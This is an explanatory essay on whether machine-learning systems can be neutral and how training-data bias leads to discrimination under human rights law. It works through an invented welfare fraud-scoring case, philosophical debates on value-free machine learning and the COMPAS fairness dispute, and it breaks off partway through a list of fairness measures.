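# Can AI Be Morally Neutral? Training-Data Bias and Human Rights Harms

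## What neutrality, bias and discrimination mean

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Public authorities use such systems in policing, health care, housing and welfare. Companies use them to sort job applications and loan requests, and people bring moral and political questions to chatbots built in much the same way. These uses raise the questions of whether such a system can be neutral between cultures and social groups, and how bias in its examples leads to discrimination that human rights law forbids. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers use the words "neutrality", "bias" and "discrimination" differently.

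### An applicant and a score

In an invented case, Samira, who came from abroad as a child and is now a citizen, applies to her city for housing benefit. A program gives her file a risk score of 82 out of 100, which estimates how likely her claim is to be fraudulent. The city sends every file that scores above 75 to an inspector and withholds the money until the inspector has finished, which can take weeks. Samira's claim is honest, so she is a false positive, meaning someone the system flags who does not have the outcome it predicts.

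The 82 comes from rules that the system derived from 10,000 old files, called its training data. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes how an algorithm finds patterns in such data to create a statistical model, which then makes predictions about new cases. Each old file has a label, either "fraud found" or "no fraud", which is the recorded answer that the system learns to predict. Certain combinations of entries tended to go with "fraud found", and Samira's file has several of them.

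The city deleted country of birth from those entries before training. But her postcode is still there, and most people on her street also came from abroad, so the postcode is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. The label is also a proxy, though a less obvious one. The city wants to know who committed fraud, but its records show only whom an inspector caught.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In the old files, 2% of applicants from abroad are labeled "fraud found", compared with 0.5% of everyone else. A system trained on those files will tend to give higher scores to people who resemble the applicants from abroad. This one flags 12% of applicants from abroad and 3% of others.

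### Three senses of neutrality

The city might reply that its program is neutral because nobody built any opinion about migrants into it. This is a claim about neutrality of aim, which means that no value foreign to the system's stated purpose influences its results. Even if we accept this claim for now, the program also needs neutrality of effect to be neutral in both senses. A system has neutrality of effect if its results do not leave one group or viewpoint better off than another. The city's program plainly does not, since the rates are 12 in 100 for one group and 3 in 100 for the other.

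The city could fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each group, so that inspectors open the same share of each group's files. The system would then be neutral in effect, at least on that one measure, but no longer neutral in aim, because its results would depend on a concern for equal burdens as well as the estimated chance of fraud. It would be neutral in aim again if the city rewrote the system's purpose to include equal burdens. Neutrality of aim is therefore an easier standard to meet than it sounds, because it depends on how the aim is worded.

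The remaining sense is neutrality between moral or political outlooks, which philosophers worked out with the state in mind. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes one version from the American political philosopher John Rawls, in which the state does nothing with the intention of promoting one "comprehensive doctrine" (roughly, a person's whole view of life and of right and wrong) over another. Rawls thought that his own theory of justice met this standard of intention, but he did not think the theory was neutral in effect. Defenders of state neutrality generally bring up neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

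Joseph Raz, a leading critic of the neutral state, instead defined neutrality by its effects, as helping or hindering the parties equally. *Neutrality, Political* describes the same choice, between neutral reasons for a law and equal impact, and makes the answer depend on the deeper values that justify neutrality. That seems right, and it explains why people can agree that a system should be neutral but disagree about whether it is.

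A benefit can fail this test while passing the others. Suppose the city's rules recognise only a married couple and their children as a household. A program that enforces those rules could keep strictly to its purpose, flag every ethnic group at the same rate, and still favour one view of the family over others. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes a similar case that involved no software, *Yocheva and Ganeva v. Bulgaria* (2021), about a monthly allowance for families in which the children had one living parent. The authorities refused it to a single mother because no father had recognised her children. The Court found that the rule was based on an outdated, stereotyped view of the family, in which a child must have two legal parents.

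Raz added that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A program that flags 4 in 100 applicants from abroad and 3 in 100 others is not neutral in effect, but it is much closer to neutral than the city's. Fisher and colleagues rely on this point when they argue that full political neutrality is impossible for language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots) and that developers should approximate it. A city choosing between two imperfect programs can likewise compare how neutral they are, even if perfect neutrality is impossible. Raz also distinguished neutrality from fairness, since acting neutrally is sometimes unfair.

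### Bias, unequal outcomes and discrimination

In statistics, bias means that an estimate misses the true value in a consistent direction. The city's old files are biased in this sense. Of the 10,000 applicants, 2,000 came from abroad. Inspectors opened 800 of their files and 800 of the other 8,000, and found 40 frauds in each batch, a rate of 5%. Clerks then recorded every unopened file as "no fraud", so the recorded fraud rate was 2% for applicants from abroad (40 of 2,000) and 0.5% for the others (40 of 8,000). If the opened files were typical of their groups, the true base rate is 5% in both, and the fourfold gap in the records exists only because inspectors opened a larger share of the files of applicants from abroad.

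An unequal outcome is a difference in results between groups, whatever its cause. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion. Bias, unequal outcomes and unlawful discrimination often occur together, as they may in Samira's city, but none of them implies another.

If all groups carry the same risk, a program that doubles everyone's estimated risk is badly biased but burdens the groups equally. An accurate program can still affect groups unequally. If people with irregular earnings file more false claims, and people from abroad more often have irregular earnings, an accurate program would flag a larger share of people from abroad. An unequal effect does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), on the French ban on covering the face in public, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the ban had specific negative effects on Muslim women who wished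 to wear the full veil, but held that France had an objective and reasonable justification.

An accurate system can still discriminate. Adding applicants' ethnicity to the file might make the scores more accurate, but the Court has held repeatedly that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin in a modern democratic society. A clerk who turns one person away because of her ethnicity discriminates against her even if the yearly totals for every group are equal. Computer scientists have written several formulas for equal treatment of groups, but a court could still find that a system satisfying one of them discriminates.

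### The legal test

The UN General Assembly's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) defines racial discrimination as any difference in treatment based on race, colour, descent or origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because this definition covers effects as well as purposes, it includes the sense of neutrality that most philosophers of the neutral state set aside. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 18* (1989) extends the same definition to every ground of discrimination in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty whose application the Committee monitors.

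The General Assembly adopted that Covenant in the same 1966 resolution as the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966). Article 2 of the civil and political covenant secures the rights in that treaty without distinction. Housing benefit is not among them, so article 2 alone would not get Samira far. Article 26 goes further: it guarantees equality before the law and protection against discrimination in general, and the Human Rights Committee reads it as a right in itself, covering any field that public authorities regulate. The Committee applied this to welfare in *Oulajin and Kaiss v. The Netherlands* (1992). A state need not have social security legislation at all, but if it does, both the legislation and its application must comply with article 26. (The economic covenant does contain a right to social security, in article 9, and the racial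 discrimination convention lists one in article 5.)

The text of Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights is narrower, since it forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's own rights. But the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to social security, employment and education, sometimes without finding that the state had violated the underlying right. The Court's guide, prepared by its registry and not binding on the judges, sets out a test that Samira's case can illustrate.

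Discrimination begins with a protected characteristic. Article 14 lists sex, race, colour, language, religion, opinion, national or social origin and several more, and leaves the list open by ending with "other status". The racial discrimination convention has a shorter list and does not apply to distinctions that a state draws between citizens and non-citizens. Samira is a citizen, so that exception does not apply to her. These texts all list national origin, but not postcode.

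She must then show either worse treatment or a disproportionate effect. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a relevantly similar situation because of a protected characteristic. This would be hard for her to show with the birthplace column gone. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intends to discriminate. The leading case, *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), resembles a dispute over a scoring system. Schools used tests of intellectual capacity to decide which children to place in special schools for pupils with learning disabilities. The designers had the majority population in mind, and nobody considered the Roma children's particular circumstances when analysing their results. Roma children were more likely to score badly and ended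 up in the special schools in disproportionate numbers, which the Court found to be indirect discrimination.

Treating everyone the same can still be discriminatory. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the law barred everyone with a criminal conviction from becoming a chartered accountant, including a man whose offence was refusing, on religious grounds, to wear a military uniform. The Court held that Greece should have treated him differently from other people with convictions. A program that processes every file identically can discriminate for the same reason.

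If an applicant shows from undisputed official statistics that a neutral rule affects a clearly higher percentage of one group, the government must show that objective factors unrelated to discrimination explain the gap. The Court may also shift the burden of proof when the facts are largely known only to the authorities, as seems likely with a city's training data.

The city would next have to name a legitimate aim and show a link between that aim and the difference in treatment. Preventing fraud would very probably count as a legitimate aim, but convenience might not. In *Darby v. Sweden* (1990), the Court did not accept a more complicated procedure as a reason for denying non-residents a reduction in church tax.

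Most of the argument would concern proportionality. The means must bear a reasonable relation to the aim and strike a fair balance between the community's interests and the individual's rights. In economic and social policy, the Court usually respects a legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It requires very weighty reasons for differences based on sex and accepts almost no justification for those based on ethnic origin. In *Oršuš and Others v. Croatia* (2010), it also held that a measure which falls mainly on one ethnic group needs appropriate safeguards. In Samira's case, a judge would want to know how many frauds the program finds that random checks would miss, how long payments stop, and whether anyone reads the file before they are stopped. The separate cut-offs are a harder problem. The Court lets states treat groups differently to correct "factual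 inequalities" between them, and sometimes faults them for not doing so, but a cut-off based on ethnic origin is hard to reconcile with its near-absolute position on ethnicity.

If the city loses, Article 2 of the civil and political covenant requires the state to provide an effective remedy, decided by a competent authority, and to enforce it. Article 6 of the racial discrimination convention adds a right to seek reparation for damage. Samira's remedy would include at least the unpaid benefit, though she would first have to learn that a program had scored her.

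### Whom the treaties bind

All of these treaties bind states. A city's welfare office is part of the state, so Samira's complaint is straightforward in that respect. If a bank had used the same program to refuse her a loan, she could not take the bank itself to the European Court. The treaties affect companies mostly by obliging states to act. Under article 2 of the racial discrimination convention, for example, each state must prohibit and end racial discrimination by "any persons, group or organization". The applicant then relies on national law.

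In May 2018 the digital rights group Access Now (2018) and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration to try to explain what this means for machine learning. *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems* keeps the legal distinction between states, which have obligations, and companies, which have a responsibility to respect rights. A state that buys a system from a contractor keeps its own obligations. It says companies should look for discriminatory outcomes, including indirect ones and those that come from unrepresentative or historically biased data, then act to prevent them and publish what they did. They should not deploy a system if they cannot reduce the risk enough. The Toronto Declaration also calls for ways to tell affected people about the harm and how to challenge a decision, which Samira would need most.

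The declaration is not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company for breaching it. *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Duha Ali objects that better-known instruments, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, are also soft law, "unenforceable against a private company on their own terms". Ali looks for enforceable equivalents in American credit and housing statutes and in the courts' disparate impact doctrine, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination.

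### Kinds of evidence

Disputes about neutrality and discrimination draw on several kinds of evidence, and people often use one kind to answer a question that requires another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- |
| Philosophical argument | Does building a system require value judgements, choices that facts and logic do not settle? |
| Mathematical proof | Which standards of equal treatment can a single system meet at once? |
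| Surveys of models' answers | Whose moral and political views do the answers resemble? |
| Experiments with human judges | Can people on opposing sides accept the same answer? |
| Models of how bias spreads | By what route could skewed records lead to skewed decisions? |
| Controlled tests | Does the result change when only a sign of group membership changes? |
| Audits of systems in use | Do real decisions differ between groups, and by how much? |
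| Case records | Who suffered harm, and what did courts or regulators do about it? |

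## Philosophical arguments about value-free machine learning

An audit can find social values in a program, but whether any engineer could have kept them out is a philosophical question. Gabbrielle Johnson asks in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) whether even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could build a value-free system for real decisions. She grants both that data, apart from any errors in them, reflect an unjust society and that working engineers yield to commercial pressure. In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of people thought such systems could be free of human bias, and 58% thought they would always reflect it.

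Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A learning system goes beyond its data. It draws a rule from old cases and applies the rule to new ones.
2. Any finite set of data is consistent with more than one rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination.
3. To settle on one rule, the system needs assumptions that do not come from the data, such as a preference for simple rules.
4. Defenders of value-free science accept this, but they allow only epistemic values, meaning qualities that are supposed to lead towards truth. The usual list comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
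5. No clean line separates epistemic values from social ones, so choosing by Kuhn's list already brings social values in.
6. Even with a clean line, somebody must decide how much evidence is enough to act on, and that depends on how bad the possible mistakes are.
7. So a system that makes decisions affecting people cannot be value-free, even in principle.

A small example illustrates underdetermination. Suppose that in the old files of Samira's city, the people with gaps in their earnings were exactly the people who had recently moved house. A rule that flags earnings gaps fits those files as well as a rule that flags recent moves. Then a fruit picker applies who earns nothing each winter and has lived at the same address for ten years. The earnings rule flags her and the moving rule does not, and the old files contain no evidence that favors either rule.

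### The line between epistemic and social values

Johnson draws two arguments against the line between epistemic and non-epistemic values from Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science. One is about justification. Kuhn counted agreement with accepted theories as a virtue, but Longino favored novelty in fields whose accepted theories had helped keep women subordinate. A scientist who prefers novelty for that reason is taking a political position. On this view, a scientist who prefers agreement is too, because she is content with the theories as they stand. If she defends her preference by citing another epistemic value, she has to justify that value as well, and the regress has no obvious end.

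The other argument is that an epistemic value takes on the politics of the setting where people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in their metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, leaving many unfit to drive the next morning. She blames an attachment to simplicity in a setting where researchers treated the male body as the standard. An engineer makes a similar choice between a simple model with a fixed form and a more flexible one that can capture differences between subgroups.

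The Ambien case supports Johnson's argument about simplicity less than it seems to. The single dose was wrong for women, and researchers who cared only about truth would have had good reason to check it. The case may therefore be an example of bad science and not evidence that good science needs political values. Johnson could answer that no trial can test for every difference between people, so somebody has to decide which ones to test for. That answer seems right, but it depends less on the nature of simplicity than on what happens when researchers overlook someone, which is closer to her argument about the consequences of mistakes.

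### The cost of mistakes

That argument comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely. Scientists must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson compares a program that recognises human shapes to switch on office lights, for which 70% accuracy would be tolerable, with one that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, describe how Heather Douglas revived the argument in the 2000s, using cases such as a suspected air pollutant. Wrongly calling it toxic leads to needless alarm and regulation, while wrongly calling it safe harms people's health.

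For a benefit claim, we can put numbers on this. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. If the city flags the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, because the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p. If it pays without checking, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

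p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Take a claimant whose probability of fraud is 0.7.

| Judgement about the two mistakes | Threshold | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of paying | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally bad (1 and 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Flag |
| False alarm nine times worse (9 and 1) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | Pay |
| Miss nine times worse (1 and 9) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.3 | Flag |

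The data, the model and the estimate of 0.7 are the same in every row. More data might change the 0.7, but the nine could not be derived from any number of old files. The city can find out how long payments usually stop and how much money it loses to fraud. Those facts help, but the city must still decide how bad a family's missed rent is compared with a wrongful payment, and whether a month without money matters more when the family has no savings.

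Samira's city made such a judgement, perhaps without noticing, when it set its cut-off at 75 out of 100. If the scores were true probabilities, that cut-off would amount to judging a false alarm three times as bad as a miss. But the scores cannot be true probabilities, at least for applicants from abroad. Of those applicants, 12% score above 75, so at least 9% of all applicants from abroad would have to be committing fraud. Judging from the files that inspectors opened, the rate appears to be about 5%.

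The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. On this view, the program that outputs 0.7 is value-free, and only the city's threshold reflects values. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American judges, can be defended this way. Its maker's guide describes the score as the first of five steps and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners.

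Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Johnson leaves this dispute open, and even allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey's defenders have in mind. She objects that the reply protects very few real systems, because most of them go on to classify people. She adds that risk scores sway judges' rulings, regardless of the guide's intent.

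Jeffrey's reply is somewhat persuasive as a claim about who is responsible. If a contractor supplies only probabilities and the city sets the threshold, the city makes the value judgement, and complaints about the threshold should go to the city. But someone still makes that judgement, and it determines whether Samira gets her money on time.

### Epistemic reasons for design choices

In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, Tom Sterkenburg accepts that value judgements are unavoidable in practice but thinks some of the steps towards that conclusion are too quick. The fact that data need supplementing does not imply that social values are what supplements them. Machine learning textbooks are full of reasons for preferring one method to another that look purely epistemic.

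Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject. A standard general rule is to pick, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. A theorem shows that if the set of candidates is limited enough and the training sample is large enough, this rule will very probably pick a model that is almost as accurate on new cases as the best candidate. This holds whatever process generates the cases, provided that the training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same process. An engineer who keeps the models simple may therefore be doing so for accuracy, with no view about the social order.

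The theorem does not specify which set of candidates to start from, and the "no free lunch" theorems show that no set works well for every problem. But a designer can choose one based on her beliefs about the subject. Sterkenburg's example is a neural network from 1989 that read handwritten digits from American zip codes. Its designers assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in others. This assumption was a belief about shapes that did not come from the training data, but they had good reason to hold it.

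Epistemic reasons such as accuracy did not fully determine the design of the same network, and convenience helped to settle some choices. Its designers treated mail passing through one post office in Buffalo, New York, as representative enough. They measured error by squared differences because their training method could not work with a plain count of mistakes. Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements always enter when somebody turns theory into a working algorithm, although he leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values.

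That open question matters for Samira, since a choice made for an engineer's convenience need not favour anybody. If Sterkenburg is right about step 5, Johnson's conclusion has to rest mostly on the argument about the harm mistakes cause. Sterkenburg barely discusses that argument, except to note that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its kind. It is also the most directly relevant to a decision to stop somebody's payments. His defence of accuracy is limited here too, because the theorem guarantees accuracy only in predicting the city's labels, which are only a proxy for fraud.

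### Aims with several dimensions

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Milo Phillips-Brown (2023) asks whether any algorithm can have neutrality of aim, meaning that no values foreign to its aim influence it. An algorithm's aim is what algorithms of its kind are for, regardless of what its owner hopes to gain. A search engine's aim is relevance, even if the company behind it seeks profit. Many photocopiers are not neutral in this sense because they are designed not to copy banknotes, but few people mind.

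His main example is internet search. In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. The EU later fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. Foundem's founders had started a campaign for search neutrality, the principle that relevance alone should decide how results are ranked.

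Phillips-Brown argues that nobody could build a search engine that ranks pages by relevance alone, because relevance has several dimensions. A search for "hurricane" might return two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form, but its example is the obscure Hurricane Hortense. The other is brief and covers the famous Hurricane Katrina. Suppose the first page scores 8 out of 10 for detail and 4 for prominence, and the second scores 4 and 8. If detail counts for 60% and prominence for 40%, the first page wins by 6.4 to 5.6. With the weights swapped, it loses by the same margin. Relevance does not determine the weights, so whoever ranks the pages must rely on some other value to choose them.

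One might object that the user's purpose supplies the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed anything at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. If one of them typed the question into a search engine, knowing which man it was would tell us which pages are relevant. Phillips-Brown agrees that some purposes settle the weights completely. But a child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity, with no particular fact in mind, has a purpose that leaves the weights open. His argument requires only that some searches be like hers.

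Choosing at random does not help either, because someone must first decide what to be neutral between. A newspaper might be able to interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, each candidate has the same chance, but a Republican is twice as likely to be interviewed as a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, both parties have the same chance, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance.

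Although a search engine cannot be perfectly neutral, it can always rank a page above another that is less relevant on every dimension. External values must "supplement" relevance when it leaves the order open, but they need not "override" it by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the EU accused Google of doing. So a company cannot excuse favouritism by saying that perfect neutrality is impossible.

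Overriding a system's aim can be right. For example, a search engine that refuses to return child sexual abuse material overrides relevance for the people looking for it. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is not in itself good or bad, or fair or unfair. The judgment depends on which values influence the results and whether they supplement or override the aim.

### From search results to jobs and benefits

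The argument applies almost unchanged to hiring. "Best qualified" has several dimensions, and an employer comparing a candidate with ten years' experience to one with better test results must decide how much each counts, because the meaning of "qualified" doesn't settle it. But the objection from purposes is stronger here, because an employer who needs someone to run a night ward from Monday knows far more about what she wants than a curious child does. A precise job description might settle most comparisons, but many employers don't have one, and deciding what the job is for can itself favour one kind of applicant.

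The argument is harder to apply to a fraud score, since the probability of fraud is a single quantity. Underdetermination still arises in other ways, including the choice of threshold. Phillips-Brown describes a system that sorts foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home, and asks whether "high" should begin at 10%, 20% or 50%. The aim of sorting them does not settle that, just as the aim of catching fraud does not settle the city's cut-off. The city also has to decide what counts as fraud. A careless mistake about overtime and a forged tenancy might both count, and so might a loss of €50 and a loss of €20,000. Once the amount matters as well as the probability, the aim has two dimensions again.

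The larger difference is in what people can do about the result. Someone who dislikes a ranking of web pages can scroll down, whereas Samira has no other result to choose and still has to pay her rent. The law also gives a city less freedom than it gives a search company. Phillips-Brown says a group has some standing to complain if a system disadvantages it under one weighting when another would have served the aim just as well. This closely resembles indirect discrimination. If the city chooses a cut-off or a definition of fraud that disadvantages people from abroad much more than another that would serve its aim equally well, it will struggle to show that its choice was proportionate.

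A rule can also discriminate even if no outside value is built into it. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Catherine Stinson (2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The same rule disadvantaged nobody at an exam Stinson once supervised, where students were assigned to halls alphabetically, because every hall had the same desks and lighting.

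### Are human rights neutral between cultures?

If machine learning can't be value-free, human rights look like a good source of values, since governments all over the world have accepted them, at least on paper. But people disputed their neutrality even before the Universal Declaration was adopted. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which the UN commission preparing the Declaration received in June 1947. The statement warned against a declaration "conceived only in terms of the values prevalent" in Western Europe and America.

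Herskovits argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. He also argued that nobody has discovered a scientific technique for ranking cultures by quality, and that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will apply less well to humanity as a whole. He was thinking of colonialism, in which Western powers had used talk of a civilising mission to deny millions of people control of their own affairs.

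This was a reasonable warning, but the argument has a serious flaw. If all standards are relative to a culture, then so is the standard that cultures deserve respect, and a colonial power that does not share it has broken no rule of its own. Yet Herskovits clearly thought that colonial powers had done wrong. Even if there is no technique for ranking whole cultures, particular practices, such as slavery, may still be wrong everywhere.

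The anthropologists later reversed their position. In a 1999 declaration, the American Anthropological Association took the Universal Declaration as its "base line" and accepted a responsibility to protest when any society denies people the chance to realise their humanity. Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* reaffirmed that commitment but called earlier attempts to write down human rights "culture-bound". It also says Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, although the 1947 text carries the name of the Association's executive board.

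The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration on 10 December 1948. The United Nations (1948) recorded 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, with two of the 58 members not voting. China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Pakistan and Siam were among those in favour. People from outside the West also helped shape the text. Malay Mail (2023) reports that the Indian women's rights advocate Hansa Mehta is widely credited with changing "All men are born free and equal" to "All human beings".

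According to EBSCO's reference article on the Declaration, Saudi Arabia abstained because of what the text said about women's rights and about leaving one faith for another, and South Africa because of its stance on racial discrimination. The six remaining abstainers were communist states, including the Soviet Union, that disliked how the text handled economic and social rights. The vote is good evidence that governments from many traditions could accept the text, but poor evidence about the peoples Herskovits was worried about, most of whom still lived under colonial rule. Africa had only four votes, including apartheid South Africa's.

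By 1993 many former colonies were independent, and some of their governments raised the objection again. Asian states met in Bangkok that spring to prepare for a world conference on human rights. The Thai prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, told the meeting that changes in practice "must emerge primarily from within". The Independent reported this as a criticism of Western governments that attached human rights conditions to aid and trade. The United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia of the World Conference* (1993), better known as the *Bangkok Declaration*, called human rights "universal in nature" but asked states to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different historical backgrounds.

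In June the full conference adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), which states that the universal nature of human rights is "beyond question". Governments kept Bangkok's phrase about particularities, but added that every state has a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system.

Asians disagreed among themselves about this, so the dispute was not simply between Asia and the West. A government that speaks for a culture may contradict the views of many people in it. Green Left's *Human rights* reported that, before the Bangkok governments published their text, Asian non-governmental organisations released a statement holding that international solidarity with people struggling for their rights did not encroach on national sovereignty. The Asian Human Rights Charter, available from HURIGHTS Osaka as *Our Common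 Humanity* (1998), is blunter and calls "Asian Values" a "thin disguise" for authoritarianism.

### Agreement for different reasons

Charles Taylor's *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996) offers an alternative to basing human rights on one true foundation or on none. Following Rawls, Taylor imagines an "overlapping consensus", in which groups with incompatible views of God and human nature agree on certain norms of conduct, each for its own reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain described the same idea in 1949. He was certain that only his own justification of rights was sound, but also that he could agree in practice with people who thought the same of theirs.

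Taylor leaves open whether the consensus would use the language of rights. Many societies hold that killing is wrong, but a right to life also gives its holder a part in enforcing that norm and the power to waive it. He separates this legal form from the individualistic philosophy that grew up around it in the West, and suggests that a society might adopt either without the other. Someone in Samira's position needs the legal form, because without it officials could have a duty to treat applicants evenly that no applicant could enforce.

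He presents all this as a possibility and attributes his confidence in it partly to his "optimistic nature". He suspects that both the legal form and the philosophy would have to change before everyone could accept them.

Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even if somebody found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and a powerful AI system that followed it would impose one group's values on everyone else. He therefore proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept. Human rights are his leading candidate because writers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

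Gabriel acknowledges that negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, have wide support but give a designer little guidance, while positive rights, such as those to health care or shelter, give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also apply mainly between states and individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine. He also cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on principles such as fairness and transparency, but their interpretations of those principles varied greatly, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

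Later writers have taken different sides of his trade-off. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) keeps to the narrower list because states are more likely to agree on it. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) treats human rights as a baseline on which particular communities can build. As a positive right, housing benefit seems to have a weaker claim to universal recognition. But Samira does not have to show that every culture recognises a right to housing benefit, because her complaint is that the city, having chosen to pay it, pays it unequally.

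### Non-discrimination as a moral commitment

A norm that many traditions accept is not neutral between all outlooks. The ban on racial discrimination conflicts with what the South African government of 1948 believed, and equality between men and women conflicts with part of what the Saudi delegation was defending. An overlapping consensus can make such norms legitimate to people who disagree about much else, but not to those who reject the norms themselves. A developer who builds non-discrimination into a system sides against the people who reject it.

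If Phillips-Brown is right, a system is not worse simply for lacking neutrality, so Samira's lawyer cannot win by proving that the city's program contains values. But the city cannot answer a complaint by calling the program neutral either. Its view of how much worse a false alarm is than a miss is currently hidden in the number 75. The city has to state and justify that view so that a council or a court can disagree with it.

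A commitment to treating ethnic groups equally also leaves room for neutrality on other matters. Developers with that commitment can still try to build a chatbot that favours no political party, an aim they can at least approximate. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality because it excludes only values of a particular kind.

People who accept non-discrimination can still disagree about what it requires. One official may think the city should flag the same share of every group, while another may think the share of honest applicants who are wrongly flagged should be the same in every group. Some of the standards people propose for non-discrimination cannot all be met at once.

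## Mathematical limits on equal treatment of groups

The best-known example of such a conflict is COMPAS, an American score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the investigative newsroom ProPublica in 2016, showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as higher risk much more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS is now an old program, but most of the later mathematics starts from this dispute.

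### The dispute over COMPAS

The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial scores and used names and dates of birth to match people to later criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They tested that prediction by checking for a new arrest within two years, a proxy for crime that depends partly on whom the police arrest. The table covers the Black and white defendants with two full years of records. Its first and last rows can be calculated from the reporters' counts.

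| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged, among everyone in the group | 59% | 35% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as likely to reoffend. But about six in ten flagged defendants did reoffend, whatever their race. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that the scores were roughly calibrated, but that the gap in error rates persisted across the possible cut-offs, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

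### Four measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of equal treatment. Most of the argument about COMPAS involves these four:

- Calibration: a given score corresponds to the same real frequency of the outcome in every group. If 30% of white defendants with a score of 4 reoffend, so do 30% of Black defendants with a score of 4.
- Equal positive predictive value (PPV): among the people a system flags, the same share in each group really have the outcome.
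- Equal error rates: the false positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses.
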